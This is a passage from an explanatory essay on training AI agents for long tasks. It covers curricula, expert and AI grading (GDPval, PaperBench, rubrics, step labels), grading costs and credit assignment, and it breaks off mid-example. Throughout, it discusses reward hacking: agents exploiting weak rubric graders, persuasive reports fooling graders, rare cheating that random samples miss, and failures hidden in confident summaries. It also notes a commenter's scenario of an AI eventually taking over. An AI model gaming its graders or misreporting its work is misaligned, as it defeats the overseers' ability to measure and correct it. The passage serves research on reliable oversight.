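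One argument for training on truly long tasks comes from a discussion under Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case* (2025). A model that practises proving simple lemmas, the small results used to build larger proofs, may never learn which lemmas are worth proving. To prove a theorem that takes months of exploration, it has to develop that judgement. Choosing experiments in research requires similar judgement, and a model wouldn't learn it from *h1*'s chains or a list of ready-made subtasks.

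The main objection in that discussion is that reinforcement learning works only if the model is already fairly likely to find a correct trajectory. A model without judgement about lemmas would almost never prove the hard theorem, so it would have almost nothing to learn from. It might need a million attempts of a million tokens each, or a trillion tokens in total, to get one success. Another participant replied that even very weak models solve many maths problems given thousands of tries. A series of gradually harder problems could therefore take a model a long way, because each level makes success on the next more likely.

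*h1* offers some support for the reply. After the curriculum, the model did much better than the original on chains of six to eight problems, which were longer than any it had trained on, even when both models had 128 tries at each chain. Training on single problems did not bring this improvement. But the model could already solve the individual problems, so the experiment shows that it learned to combine skills and doesn't show whether it learned to judge what to attempt. KLong avoided the difficulty in another way, by imitating successful runs before reinforcement learning began. Dang and colleagues' results also fit a mild form of the objection, since the later parts that helped most were ones to which the model already gave a high probability.

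Ruthenis doubts that a curriculum would be enough, arguing in *A Bear Case* that models rely on memorised templates and lose track once a task becomes too complex to describe with them. The essay predicts that reinforcement learning will produce tools that work reliably on fixed kinds of task but fail on others. Two later findings count against its claim that models had hardly improved at staying on track. METR's time horizons have risen rapidly since then, and Redwood Research estimates that agents can do some software tasks that take a month or more, although it thinks the horizon at 90% reliability is much lower. But those tasks have frequent, reliable tests, so the findings don't show whether the same agents could keep a research project on course without feedback showing that they have gone wrong.

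Those results also don't show how much training on long tasks is necessary, because they don't include the length of the agents' training tasks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that a model's performance may degrade when it serves longer contexts than it trained on. Patel takes this as a hint that skills from short tasks may not extend to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. Amodei was talking about context length, which is separate from task length. In *h1*'s experiments, a training set with somewhat more short chains and fewer long ones did as well as an even mix but needed more computing. A developer with few week-long tasks might likewise use more short tasks and more computing, but chains of school maths problems are weak evidence that this would work for such long tasks.

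## How can people grade work that took days or weeks?

A program can grade software that has good tests, but for most professional work, people have to judge the result, or at least check whatever judges it. They can do this in four ways:

| Form of grading | What the grader reads | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | The request and the finished work | How close a failure came, and where it went wrong |
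| Choice between two pieces of work | The request and both pieces | Whether either piece is good enough to use |
| Rubric | The finished work, one criterion at a time | Anything the rubric's author didn't list |
| Label on each step | The whole record of the attempt | Whether steps that each look sensible add up to a good result |

### Pass or fail, or a choice between two

*Remote Labor Index* (2025), a test of agents on freelance projects, used two of these methods. Graders judged the work from the position of a reasonable client. The instructions asked them to spend under 20 minutes passing or failing a piece of work and under 30 minutes comparing two pieces, and on average they took 11.4 and 17.4 minutes. Three people graded each piece and the majority decided.

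Graders agreed on 94.4% of the pass-or-fail judgements but only 56.9% of the comparisons, where they could also call a tie. The best agent passed only 2.5% of the projects, according to *DAYJOB* (2026), a newer test of professional work. Two graders who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time, so the 94.4% is less impressive than it looks. On the comparisons, graders picked opposite winners only 5.9% of the time, so most disagreements were about whether to call a tie. *Remote Labor Index* predicts that agreement on pass or fail will drop as AI work gets more complex, unless more experienced graders spend longer on it.

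Comparing attempts is more useful for training when nearly all of them fail. At a 2.5% pass rate, about four in five groups of eight attempts would contain no success for GRPO to learn from, but a grader could still pick the best of the eight failures.

### Experts comparing professional work

The best-documented case of experts grading longer work is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, chosen because they pay the most in total wages and consist mainly of computer work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks, such as writing a legal document or redesigning a factory layout. Reviewers checked each task about five times on average.

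OpenAI published 220 of the tasks. These take a professional about 6.7 hours on average in the paper's cost analysis, but 9.5 hours in another of its tables. The professionals estimated the times themselves, and other experts checked the estimates. The longest task in the full set takes 605 hours, about 15 working weeks.

To grade an attempt, an expert from the same occupation received the request, any reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a person. The expert ranked the pieces and explained the ranking. Grading took 109 minutes on average the first time an expert graded a given task, over a quarter of the time needed to do the task. Each model attempted each published task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. The grading wasn't perfectly blind, because models have recognisable styles and Grok's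 work sometimes included its name.

Two experts agreed 71% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one picked a winner and the other called a tie. Random choices between win and loss would give 50%. If one piece is always better and graders err independently, 71% agreement means each grader is right about 82% of the time, and the majority of three is right about 92% of the time. But some of the disagreement is probably a difference in taste, which extra graders can't remove.

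OpenAI also trained an automated grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time. It agreed with them less often on work by OpenAI's stronger models.

Appearance seems to affect these judgements. Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons on plain-text tasks but 48% on PowerPoint presentations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025). The tasks differed as well as the formats, so appearance may not explain the whole gap. Prompting GPT-5 to check its work thoroughly, mainly for formatting faults, raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. This is not necessarily a bias, since a client would also care about a broken slide. But an agent rewarded on such comparisons could gain more by improving its charts than by rechecking the numbers in them.

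A lost comparison can also mean very different things. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review cases where GPT-5 had lost. These experts most often judged its work acceptable but weaker than the person's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in 23% the new expert preferred GPT-5's version. Training on the original choices would treat a slightly weaker report and a dangerous medical error as the same loss.

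### Rubrics and projects with several stages

A rubric can give those two cases different scores. It also helps the grader know where to look, which matters more as the work gets larger. *DAYJOB* gives the agent a brief request and a large collection of files, and the result counts as a success only if it meets every criterion in the task's rubric.

Small grading errors matter more under a rule that strict. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), people labelled 732 rubric items across 60 submissions and settled their disagreements. An AI grader then matched 96.86% of their labels. Each submission had about 12 items, so if mismatches occur at random, the AI grader would match every label in only about two-thirds of submissions. With partial credit, one wrong label in twelve would change the score by only a twelfth.

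*DeliverBench* (2026) tests agents on professional projects with several stages. The agent keeps one workspace and builds on its earlier files, so mistakes carry forward unless it fixes them. The benchmark saves and scores what the agent submits at each stage as well as the final package, including whether the files are consistent with each other. For the two-week reproduction, a person could grade the cleaned data from day two and the code from day four without reading thousands of turns. If the agent found and fixed a mistake in the data on day six, the day-two version would get a low score and the final version a high one.

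Rubrics work best when experts agree on what belongs in them. In an essay on automating AI safety research, Joe Carlsmith argues that people have a good record of evaluating work in the experimental sciences and mathematics, because experiments and proofs help settle disagreements. Their record is much weaker in philosophy and in forecasting the long-term future, where people mostly have to think and argue, and experts disagree for decades. Two researchers could probably agree on a rubric for reproducing a paper, but might not agree on one for deciding whether the paper's question was worth asking.

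Carlsmith also points out that people who review a colleague's work usually have good reason to believe the colleague was trying to do it well. A grader can't assume this about an agent whose training rewards high grades. Checking the agent's work therefore takes longer than checking a person's, even if their reports look the same.

### Labels on each step

Modern step labelling began with school mathematics. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) used GSM8K, the collection that *h1* later joined into chains. Annotators saw a problem, a correct solution and a model's solution, and identified the model's first major mistake. Every step before it counted as correct, and that step and everything after it as incorrect, so one judgement labelled a whole solution. The researchers discarded about 20% of the data because some annotators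 disagreed with others too often and some problems were ambiguous. This left 1,560 solutions with 9,856 labelled steps.

Uesato and colleagues then compared several ways to train a 70-billion-parameter model. The model wrote 96 solutions to each test problem. The first two rows below use the most common answer among them, while in the other rows a trained scorer helped pick the solution.

| Training | Wrong final answer | Right answer with a wrong step |
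|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct final answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of people's worked solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, plus a scorer trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, plus a scorer trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Models trained with feedback on their final answers got nearly as many answers right as models trained to imitate worked solutions, but their reasoning was worse. One model correctly answered that a man who uses six face masks a day needs 12 for two days, but its explanation was that "there are 2 days in a day".

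The scorer trained only on final answers was surprisingly good at judging individual steps. Its predictions matched people's step labels 85% of the time but matched the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for it than working out the answer. They warn that the finding may not hold in other fields, where a bad step is more likely to lead to a good result than in mathematics.

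The figures for reasoning errors are also uncertain, even though each solution was a few lines of school arithmetic. For the model in the first row, both annotators found a mistake in 7.9% of the solutions with correct answers, but at least one found a mistake in 31.7%.

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model trained with step labels got the right answer significantly more often than one trained on outcomes. It solved 78% of a representative sample of problems from MATH, a harder collection. They collected 800,000 step labels from people, about 80 times as many as in the earlier study, and made the labelling more efficient by choosing which solutions to send to people.

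Differences in difficulty and scale could explain why the studies reached different conclusions. One of Uesato and colleagues' best models got 17.8% of GSM8K problems wrong by majority vote, but 64.6% of the pre-algebra problems in MATH. On harder problems, a wrong final answer may give less information about which step failed. The earlier study also had so few step labels that its step scorer started as a copy of the scorer trained on final answers, which makes it less surprising that the two performed alike. Since difficulty and scale both changed, comparing the studies can't show which mattered more. Step labels slightly reduced wrong answers in the earlier study too, so the results don't contradict each other outright.

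Few researchers now depend on people to label every step. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes human labels as high-quality but expensive, slow and hard to scale. Many projects instead estimate labels from how often a model succeeds when it continues from a given step, and others use formal verification software. Step scorers also generalise less well than their early success suggested. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports that they typically fail on mathematics harder than GSM8K and MATH, and do worse than language models prompted to criticise each step. *VeriGate* (2026) warns against using them as the main reward, since the model being trained can learn to exploit their mistakes.

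Most of this research still concerns formal reasoning, as *PRO-Step* (2026) notes, because logic determines whether a step is correct. An agent's actions are harder to label. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) observes that a single action often isn't clearly right or wrong, so researchers have to estimate its correctness from what eventually happens.

The first-mistake rule would also mislabel good work on long tasks. If a grader treated the wrong setting on day six of the reproduction as a major mistake, they would have to label everything from then on as incorrect, including the fix on day eight. Labelling each turn on its own merits avoids this, but 2,000 turns at one minute each would take 33 hours, and each turn would probably take longer because the grader has to remember what the agent knew at that point. Labelling a few dozen important decisions would be more realistic,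 if someone can find them.

Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and step feedback otherwise. For a computer chip, outcome feedback can use measurements such as power consumption and area, while step feedback would require experts who understand chip layout in detail. Many long tasks have neither a complete measure nor an expert with time to follow every step.

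### What it costs to grade the two-week task

GDPval's figures allow a rough estimate. If grading takes the same share of the working time as it did there, one attempt at the 80-hour reproduction takes about 22 hours to grade. Patwardhan and colleagues' figures imply a wage of about $47 an hour. This is probably too low, because they used median wages for the occupations and hired unusually experienced people. Suppose each grader works 500 hours over three months, and one person grades each attempt:

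| Training run | Attempts | Hours of grading | Graders needed | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tasks, 8 attempts each | 160 | 3,500 | 7 | $160,000 |
| 1,000 tasks, 8 attempts each | 8,000 | 173,000 | 345 | $8.2 million |
| The same 1,000 tasks ten times | 80,000 | 1.7 million | 3,450 | $82 million |

Using three graders per attempt would triple these costs. A large AI company could pay even the last bill, but it might not find 3,450 people who can judge whether someone has reproduced a machine-learning paper correctly. A team of 100 could grade about 2,300 attempts in three months, enough for eight attempts at each of 290 tasks. With more attempts than that, it would have to leave some ungraded.

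The wait for grades could make grading every attempt impractical sooner than that. One person needs nearly three working days to do 22 hours of grading. Over 200 successive updates, the wait adds up to more than two years, however many graders the company hires. Several people could split the grading of each attempt, but each would first have to read the paper.

How long grading takes is partly a choice. At 20 minutes each, a handful of people could grade all 8,000 attempts in three months. Twenty minutes is enough to compare the numbers in the final report with the published ones, but not to tell whether the agent copied them.

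Developers can save time without making every grade that superficial:

- **Give all the attempts at one task to the same person.** If 8 of the 22 hours go on understanding the paper and its method, grading eight attempts together takes about a third less time than giving them to eight people.
- **Check only some of the criteria.** A grader could check 10 randomly chosen criteria out of 50. If the attempt met half of the 50, the estimated score would typically be off by about 0.14. The four example scores used earlier to explain GRPO had a standard deviation of 0.19, so this much error could easily change their order.
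- **Grade a random sample of attempts.** Grading 5% of the 8,000 attempts would take about 8,600 hours instead of 173,000.

If people grade only a random sample of attempts, the model needs another source of reward to train on the rest. An AI grader of the kind PaperBench uses can provide it, and people can use their sample to check that grader. This can save a lot of human grading, because the sample doesn't need to grow with the training run. If the AI grader is wrong about 10% of the time, 400 human grades will usually measure its error rate to within 3 percentage points, whether the run has 8,000 attempts or 80,000.

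Random samples can easily miss rare problems. If the agent cheats in one attempt in a thousand, a random sample of 400 attempts has only a one-in-three chance of including a case. Training can make the cheating common before the next sample, so people also need to look at suspicious attempts, such as those that score unusually well.

### Waiting for events to settle the grade

Some work can't be graded just by examining it, however long the grader takes. An expert can study a business strategy for a week and still not know whether it will make money. The company could wait to find out, but Carlsmith notes that training on such distant results takes a long time and that examples are scarce. If each result takes six months and each training update has to wait for the one before it, 200 updates would take a century.

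One reader replied that people went to the Moon without training on Moon landings. The reader imagined giving an AI $100,000 and promising it a reward if it turned this into $1 billion. The AI would get the reward only after a year of checks for lawbreaking. It would have no practice at this exact task, but would plan for the reward as a person might. The reader doesn't recommend the scheme as safe, and expects such an AI to take over eventually.

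This is a good objection to the idea that an agent must practise every task at full length. But it depends on the AI already being able to plan and correct itself over several years, which is the ability developers are trying to train. The people who went to the Moon had spent their careers on shorter projects with quicker feedback, and they tested much of their equipment before the landing. The example therefore supports training on shorter tasks and hoping the skills carry over, but it doesn't show how to learn from a result that arrives years later.

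The same reader pointed out that bad work often has noticeable consequences. A company with a poor head of marketing eventually notices that it has no new customers. The lack of new customers could serve as a grade, but it arrives late and doesn't show which of the year's decisions caused it.

Another commenter argued that much of the work that seems hard to check becomes easier to check with time. A strategy memo, for example, is easier to judge after six months, once its predictions have come true or failed. AI companies already receive some delayed feedback, such as complaints weeks after a conversation, and could get more by having the model ask users to report back. But the commenter accepted that some questions, such as whether a plan for AI safety research is any good, may remain open even after two years.

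Even when the result of a project arrives, it can be a poor grade for a single attempt. Suppose a good strategy succeeds 60% of the time and a bad one 40%. If good and bad strategies are equally common, judging a strategy by one result is right only 60% of the time, below the 82% estimated above for a single GDPval grader. It takes many results to tell such strategies apart reliably, and long projects produce few.

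Delayed results are probably more useful for testing graders than for training the agent directly. Experts could grade 500 strategy memos when the agent writes them, and the company could check six months later how the strategies turned out. If the better-graded half succeeded 55% of the time and the other half 45%, the grades would probably help predict success. Training could then use similar grades, which would require one six-month wait instead of 200.

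A developer could avoid waiting for results by using old cases. For example, it could give the agent the information that a company had in 2015, ask for a strategy and compare it with what happened later. But if the model was trained on text from after 2015, that text may include the outcome. And if the company never tried the agent's strategy, there is no result to judge it by.

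## How far can AI graders replace or assist people?

AI graders could ease the shortage of experts and the wait for grades, because they can grade thousands of attempts at once. In GDPval, an automated grader agreed with experts almost as often as the experts agreed with each other. But that grader chose the better of two documents, which is a smaller job than deciding whether a folder of code, logs and results reproduces a research paper. Researchers usually make the larger job manageable by splitting it into many small questions.

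### Grading with a rubric tree

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) did this for 20 machine-learning papers, which Liu and colleagues later used to test KLong. At the top of each tree is the requirement that the agent has reproduced the paper. Below it are the paper's main contributions, then the parts of each contribution, and so on down to criteria that an expert who knows the paper could check in under 15 minutes.

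Two research engineers drafted each tree, and one of the paper's authors checked and corrected it. Each tree took tens of hours. The trees have 8,316 bottom-level criteria in total, ranging from 69 for one paper to 1,963 for another. Models such as OpenAI's o1 were good at explaining the papers but couldn't write a reliable rubric from start to finish. That is a reason for caution about the model-written rubrics used in KLong's training, although newer models may write better ones.

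Grading an attempt takes four steps:

1. A program copies the agent's code to a fresh machine and runs it. This makes it possible to distinguish results that the code produces from numbers the agent wrote into a file beforehand.
2. For each criterion, the grader receives the paper, the criterion and the relevant files. If there are too many files to fit in its context, it first ranks them by name and then reads at most ten.
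3. The grader answers yes or no and gives its reasons.
4. A program gives each higher level the weighted average of the scores below it.

The grader uses the source files to check criteria about whether the code looks correct. For criteria about whether the code ran or whether the results match the paper, it also sees the log of the fresh run.

The rubric suggested earlier for the two-week reproduction works the same way. If the criteria within each part count equally, an attempt might score like this:

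| Part | Weight | Criteria met | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare the data | 10% | 2 of 2 | 10 |
| Implement the method | 40% | 3 of 4 | 30 |
| Run the right experiments | 20% | 2 of 4 | 10 |
| Match the published results | 30% | 1 of 5 | 6 |

The total is 56 out of 100. One wrong verdict on the method would change the total by 10 points, and one wrong verdict on the data would change it by 5, so graders need to be most accurate on the criteria with the most weight.

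Starace and colleagues tested the grader on attempts at five papers that people had already graded. When the grader ran on OpenAI's o3-mini, its verdicts matched the human ones 83% of the time, compared with 48% for random guessing. It was much better at checking results than at checking code. On a measure called F1, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.45, it scored 0.94 on results and 0.72 on code.

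The AI grader cost about $66 per attempt, while the paper estimates that a human expert would cost $1,200, assuming 12 hours at $100 an hour. At that rate, AI grading of 8,000 attempts would cost about $530,000, compared with the earlier estimate of $8.2 million for human graders. Having the grader score whole branches of the tree at once might reduce the cost further. In a preliminary test on one attempt, this cut the cost tenfold and made the grade only slightly worse, though the same shortcut sometimes worked badly.

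### What grading errors do to the reward

Suppose a rubric has 100 equally weighted criteria. The grader accepts 90% of the criteria that an attempt meets and 20% of those it doesn't. An attempt that meets m criteria then scores, on average,

0.9m + 0.2(100 − m) = 20 + 0.7m

Work that meets 30 of the 100 criteria scores 41, because the grader correctly accepts 27 criteria and wrongly accepts 14. Work that meets 40 scores 48, so a true gain of ten criteria raises the score by only seven. In the first case the grader is right about 83 of the 100 criteria. This matches o3-mini's accuracy on PaperBench, although o3-mini may make a different mix of errors.

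The inflated score does little harm in training if the error rates are the same for every attempt, because GRPO compares attempts within a group, which cancels both the 20 and the 0.7. Random errors are a bigger problem. If the verdicts are independent, an attempt's score varies by about 3.7 points from one grading to the next, and the attempt that meets 30 criteria outscores the one that meets 40 about 9% of the time. Grading each attempt four times and averaging the scores reduces the 9% to about 0.4%.

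Averaging doesn't remove an error that the grader repeats every time. If a persuasive report leads the grader to accept 40% of the weaker attempt's unmet criteria instead of 20%, that attempt scores 55 on average and beats the better attempt's 48. A thousand gradings would only measure the 55 more precisely, and training would still reward the persuasive report.

Using several different graders helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If the errors of k graders each have variance σ², and the correlation between any two graders' errors is ρ, the variance of their average error is

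σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ) / k)

With ρ at 0.5, no number of graders can remove more than half of the variance.

Rubric graders err mostly by accepting work they should reject, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on unreliable graders. It also reports that accuracy varied widely between models, from 56% to 85% across 18 graders on the harder half of a set of disputed rubric criteria. Guessing would give 50%.

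If the error rates are known, one can try to correct for them. In the example, subtracting 20 from a score and dividing by 0.7 gives the true number of criteria met, on average. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this correction fails when error rates differ between agents, as they can if one agent produces longer records or fails in less obvious ways. Training changes the agent, so error rates measured at the start may be wrong by the end.

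### Training on rubric scores

Rubrics became popular as a reward because they extend reinforcement learning to questions that a program can't grade. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions in medicine and science. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, graded 16 answers to each question, and GRPO turned the grades into advantages. In one experiment they varied what the grader had to go on, then tested the trained models on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics by physicians:

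| What guided the grades in training | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

A reference answer and a rubric each added about 8 points alone, and 12 together. The grader did best when it read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark. Adding up separate verdicts on each rubric item did somewhat worse, and the choice of weights made little difference.

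The same GPT-4o-mini graded the HealthBench answers, so part of the gain could come from the model learning to write answers that this grader scores highly. The model also improved on a multiple-choice science test, where that explanation is less plausible, but the relative gain was at most 7%, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which shares several authors with the earlier study, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used different graders for training and for checking the results. They trained a similar model with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, and had a panel of three leading models from different companies check the results.

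With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the training score climbed steeply while the panel's score levelled off. Among the medical criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 after 200 updates and had lost a quarter of its improvement by update 450, whereas the model trained with the stronger grader reached 0.316 and was still improving. So the gains in *Rubrics as Rewards* are probably partly real, since even the weak grader produced some improvement at first, but a grader of this quality can't be trusted to measure them.

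Both graders made the same kinds of mistake. In about a third of cases, the criterion required two things and the grader accepted an answer that contained only one. Splitting such criteria, as in PaperBench's trees, can prevent some of these errors.

A better grader can't make up for what the rubric leaves out. *Checking the Checkers* reports that on 78.4% of prompts, judges without a rubric preferred the original model's answers to those of the model trained with the stronger grader. The trained model's answers covered more of the rubric's points but were less accurate and less concise.

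When a program can check part of a task, developers can combine its reward with one based on a rubric. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that used programs to grade problems with definite answers and rubrics to grade open-ended questions, and the combination did better than either alone. This approach would suit the two-week reproduction, with tests for the code and a rubric for the conclusions.

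All these comparisons involve single answers that a grader can read in seconds. KLong used rubric scores as rewards in reinforcement learning on much longer tasks, but its results don't show how rubrics compare with other rewards.

### How reliable graders are on long records

PaperBench's grader reads the finished files and ignores the record of how the agent produced them. This gives it less to review, but many computer tasks leave no such files, and a grader may need to know whether the agent did something harmful while working.

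AI graders can judge records of agents' work well when the questions are narrow. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 agreed with people on 96% of 941 rubric decisions. Two runs of the grader disagreed with each other about as often as either disagreed with people, so most of the disagreement with people could be noise.

Giving a single verdict on a whole task is harder. In *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) recorded people doing computer tasks that typically took about 120 steps. They paired each recording with the request the person had followed and with a very similar one that the recording didn't satisfy. One such request was for a logo with a triangle, but the recording showed someone drawing a pentagon, then colouring and exporting it correctly. A grader that checks only whether the work looks finished would pass it.

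These are some results from the harder part of the test. Graders with tools could search the record and open selected screenshots, while the others received the whole record at once.

| Grader | Good work accepted | Bad work rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with tools | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.5, without tools | 56.4% | 80.7% | 68.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, with tools | 75.3% | 65.4% | 70.4% |
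| Qwen 3.6 27B, without tools | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, without tools | 64.8% | 42.5% | 53.6% |

Lù and colleagues put a task in this part if three other models often misjudged it, so the figures are low by design. On the easier part, GPT-5.5 with tools averaged 92.6%. The bad examples are also unusual, because each shows a competent person completing a slightly different task. Agents' failures may be easier to spot, or harder if the agent hides them in a confident summary.

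GPT-5.5 with tools and Qwen without tools have average scores only about 3 points apart, but Qwen accepts nearly four times as much bad work, which matters for training. If 1% of attempts at a long task succeed, real successes would make up about 7% of the attempts that GPT-5.5 passes and about 2% of those that Qwen passes. For this reason, *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) argues that a false pass is worse than a false fail, which usually wastes only one sample. But when successes are very rare, rejecting a quarter of them is also a serious loss.

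Benchmark designers don't always choose a strong grader. *MyPCBench* (2026) uses Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which did little better than chance on the harder tasks in AgentHorizon. The model may still work well enough in MyPCBench because it checks one criterion at a time against the full record, a method that an earlier audit found reliable against human judgements.

Process rewards need a different judgement, about whether each step helped. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, collected over 67,000 human labels on agents' steps in 305 computer tasks, each with about nine subgoals that had to be completed in order. They compared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the people on a scale from 0 to 100:

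| Question about a step | AI grader | People |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is it for? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Is that subgoal feasible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Does the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |

The AI grader was nearly as good as people at recognising a finished subgoal but much worse at recognising progress towards one. Progress is sometimes ambiguous, such as when a step adds a feature to a program but also introduces a bug. AI grading cost about 82 cents per task, while a person needed 5 to 20 hours. At that price, a developer could afford to reward completed subgoals throughout a long task, but rewarding every step for apparent progress would add a lot of error.

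AI graders tend to be less accurate on longer records. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), their accuracy was fairly stable on records of under 4,000 tokens but fell sharply beyond 32,000, where several did worse than chance. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* cites, but did not rerun, an analysis of an older set of web tasks in which three graders recognised 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of records but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. Length may not be the cause, since longer records may come from harder tasks or less capable agents. Even so, a grader like this would mark as failures many of the successful long attempts that training most needs.

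### Helping people grade

An AI grader can also help a person grade while leaving the final decision to them. In 2018, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed recursive reward modelling, a way to extend this help to larger and larger tasks. People first train models on grading tasks small enough for people to judge unaided. They then use those models to help them grade larger pieces of work, and their grades train the next models, which can help with even larger work.

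For the reproduction, one assistant might check that the cleaned data matches the paper's description, another might look for differences between the code and the published formula, and a third might test whether the conclusions follow from the results. The person would combine their findings into a grade for the agent. Like Ought's later experiments, the scheme splits up the grading instead of the work. It assumes that helping to judge work is easier than doing it. If an assistant has learned to overlook some kind of error, every later model that people train with its help may learn to overlook it too.

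OpenAI tested the first level of this idea. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues trained models to write critiques of summaries, and people who read the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't. In 2024, OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, a model trained to find bugs in code, partly by having people insert bugs on purpose. CriticGPT caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and raised fewer false alarms.

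A false alarm wastes little time if the person can check it quickly. If an assistant raises 30 possible problems with a reproduction, 20 of them false alarms, and each takes ten minutes to check, the person spends five hours checking them, much less than the 22 hours estimated for grading the whole attempt. But if checking a warning takes a day, the person may have to accept or dismiss it without checking, which removes most of the benefit of having a person in charge.

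More recent work on agents uses models to assist in other ways. For OSWorld-Pro, a model split each task into subgoals, and people corrected the list before labelling began. *OmniStepBench* (2026) uses a second grader to review some of the positive scores from the first. The second grader found 143 scores that the evidence didn't support, often because the first had counted plausible text as completed work.

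People could use their time in the same way. In the example with 100 criteria, the grader accepts 41, 14 of them wrongly. A person who rechecked only those 41 could correct all 14 errors, leaving only the three criteria that the grader wrongly rejected. This works only if most of the grader's mistakes are wrong acceptances. GPT-5.5 often rejected good work on AgentHorizon, so a person checking its grades would also need to recheck some rejections.

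The experiments with critiques used short texts and programs, and the newer systems mostly use models to check other models. Neither shows how much better a person would grade two weeks of work with an AI assistant than alone.

### When training and evaluation share a mistake

A related problem is that the signals used to train long-running agents and the signals used to evaluate them may rest on the same assumptions about progress. Chen and colleagues call this one of the most important open questions about such agents. If both graders score a longer list of experiments as better research, an agent that runs pointless experiments will improve on both scores, and the evaluation will seem to confirm that training worked.

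An obvious precaution is to use a different grading model for evaluation than for training. KLong did this, with GPT-OSS-120B in training and o3-mini in the test. The two graders' errors could still overlap, because both models come from OpenAI and both applied rubric trees based on a paper and its code.

Even a stronger grader can have the same weakness. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which a model was trained against graders that reason before they answer. The model's text also fooled the stronger grader meant to check it, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark.

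*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks the problem by having both the training grader and a stronger model from another family grade the same answers every 20 updates. A constant bias in either grader doesn't change the gap between their scores, so a growing gap suggests that the agent is learning to exploit the training grader. But if both graders have the same weakness, exploiting it raises both scores and the gap stays small.

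Detecting a mistake that graders share therefore takes evidence that doesn't depend on the same judgement. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the panel of three models preferred the trained model when applying the training rubric. The decline in quality showed only when judges compared the answers without the rubric. For the two-week reproduction, experts who haven't seen the rubric could say which of two attempts they would rely on in their own research. If they often choose the attempt with the lower rubric score, the rubric or the grader is flawed, even if the AI graders agree with each other.

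## How can credit be calculated by comparing attempts?

AI graders are much better at recognising a finished subgoal than progress towards one. Developers can sometimes avoid having to judge progress by comparing how attempts turn out. If an agent succeeds more often after a certain step than it usually does from the point just before it, the step probably helped, even if nobody can explain why.

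Two quantities make this precise. The value of a state, V(s), is the average final reward that the current policy gets when it continues from there. Q(s, a) is the average when the policy takes action a first and then continues as usual. The advantage of the action is the difference:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose that from the start of day two, the agent reproduces the paper 30% of the time. If it follows the appendix when splitting the data, it succeeds 50% of the time, so that choice has an advantage of +0.20. The advantage also depends on the agent's policy. For example, writing careful notes has no advantage if the agent never reads them again.

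### Predicting value with a critic

One way to estimate these averages is to train a critic to predict future reward, as ArCHer and HiPER do. The change in its prediction across a step gives a first estimate of that step's advantage:

δ_t = r_t + γ · V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

Discounting future rewards by a factor γ per step favours quicker solutions and reduces the noise from distant events, but a value of γ that suits short tasks can leave almost no signal on long ones. With γ at 0.99, a success 20 steps away keeps 82% of its value, while a success 2,000 steps away keeps about two billionths. To keep half of it over 2,000 steps, γ would have to be about 0.99965.

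The critic's next prediction may be wrong, so most methods also take later steps into account. The standard formula is generalised advantage estimation, or GAE:

Â_t = δ_t + (γλ) · δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² · δ_{t+2} + …

With λ at 0, only the next prediction counts. This gives a steady estimate, but any error in the critic biases the credit. With λ and γ both at 1, the predictions in between cancel and leave the final reward minus V(s_t). Errors in the critic's later predictions no longer matter, but the credit now includes noise from the luck of everything that happened afterwards.

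The earlier example of two programs with mismatched brightness scales shows the effect. The critic's predictions were 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and then the joined program failed:

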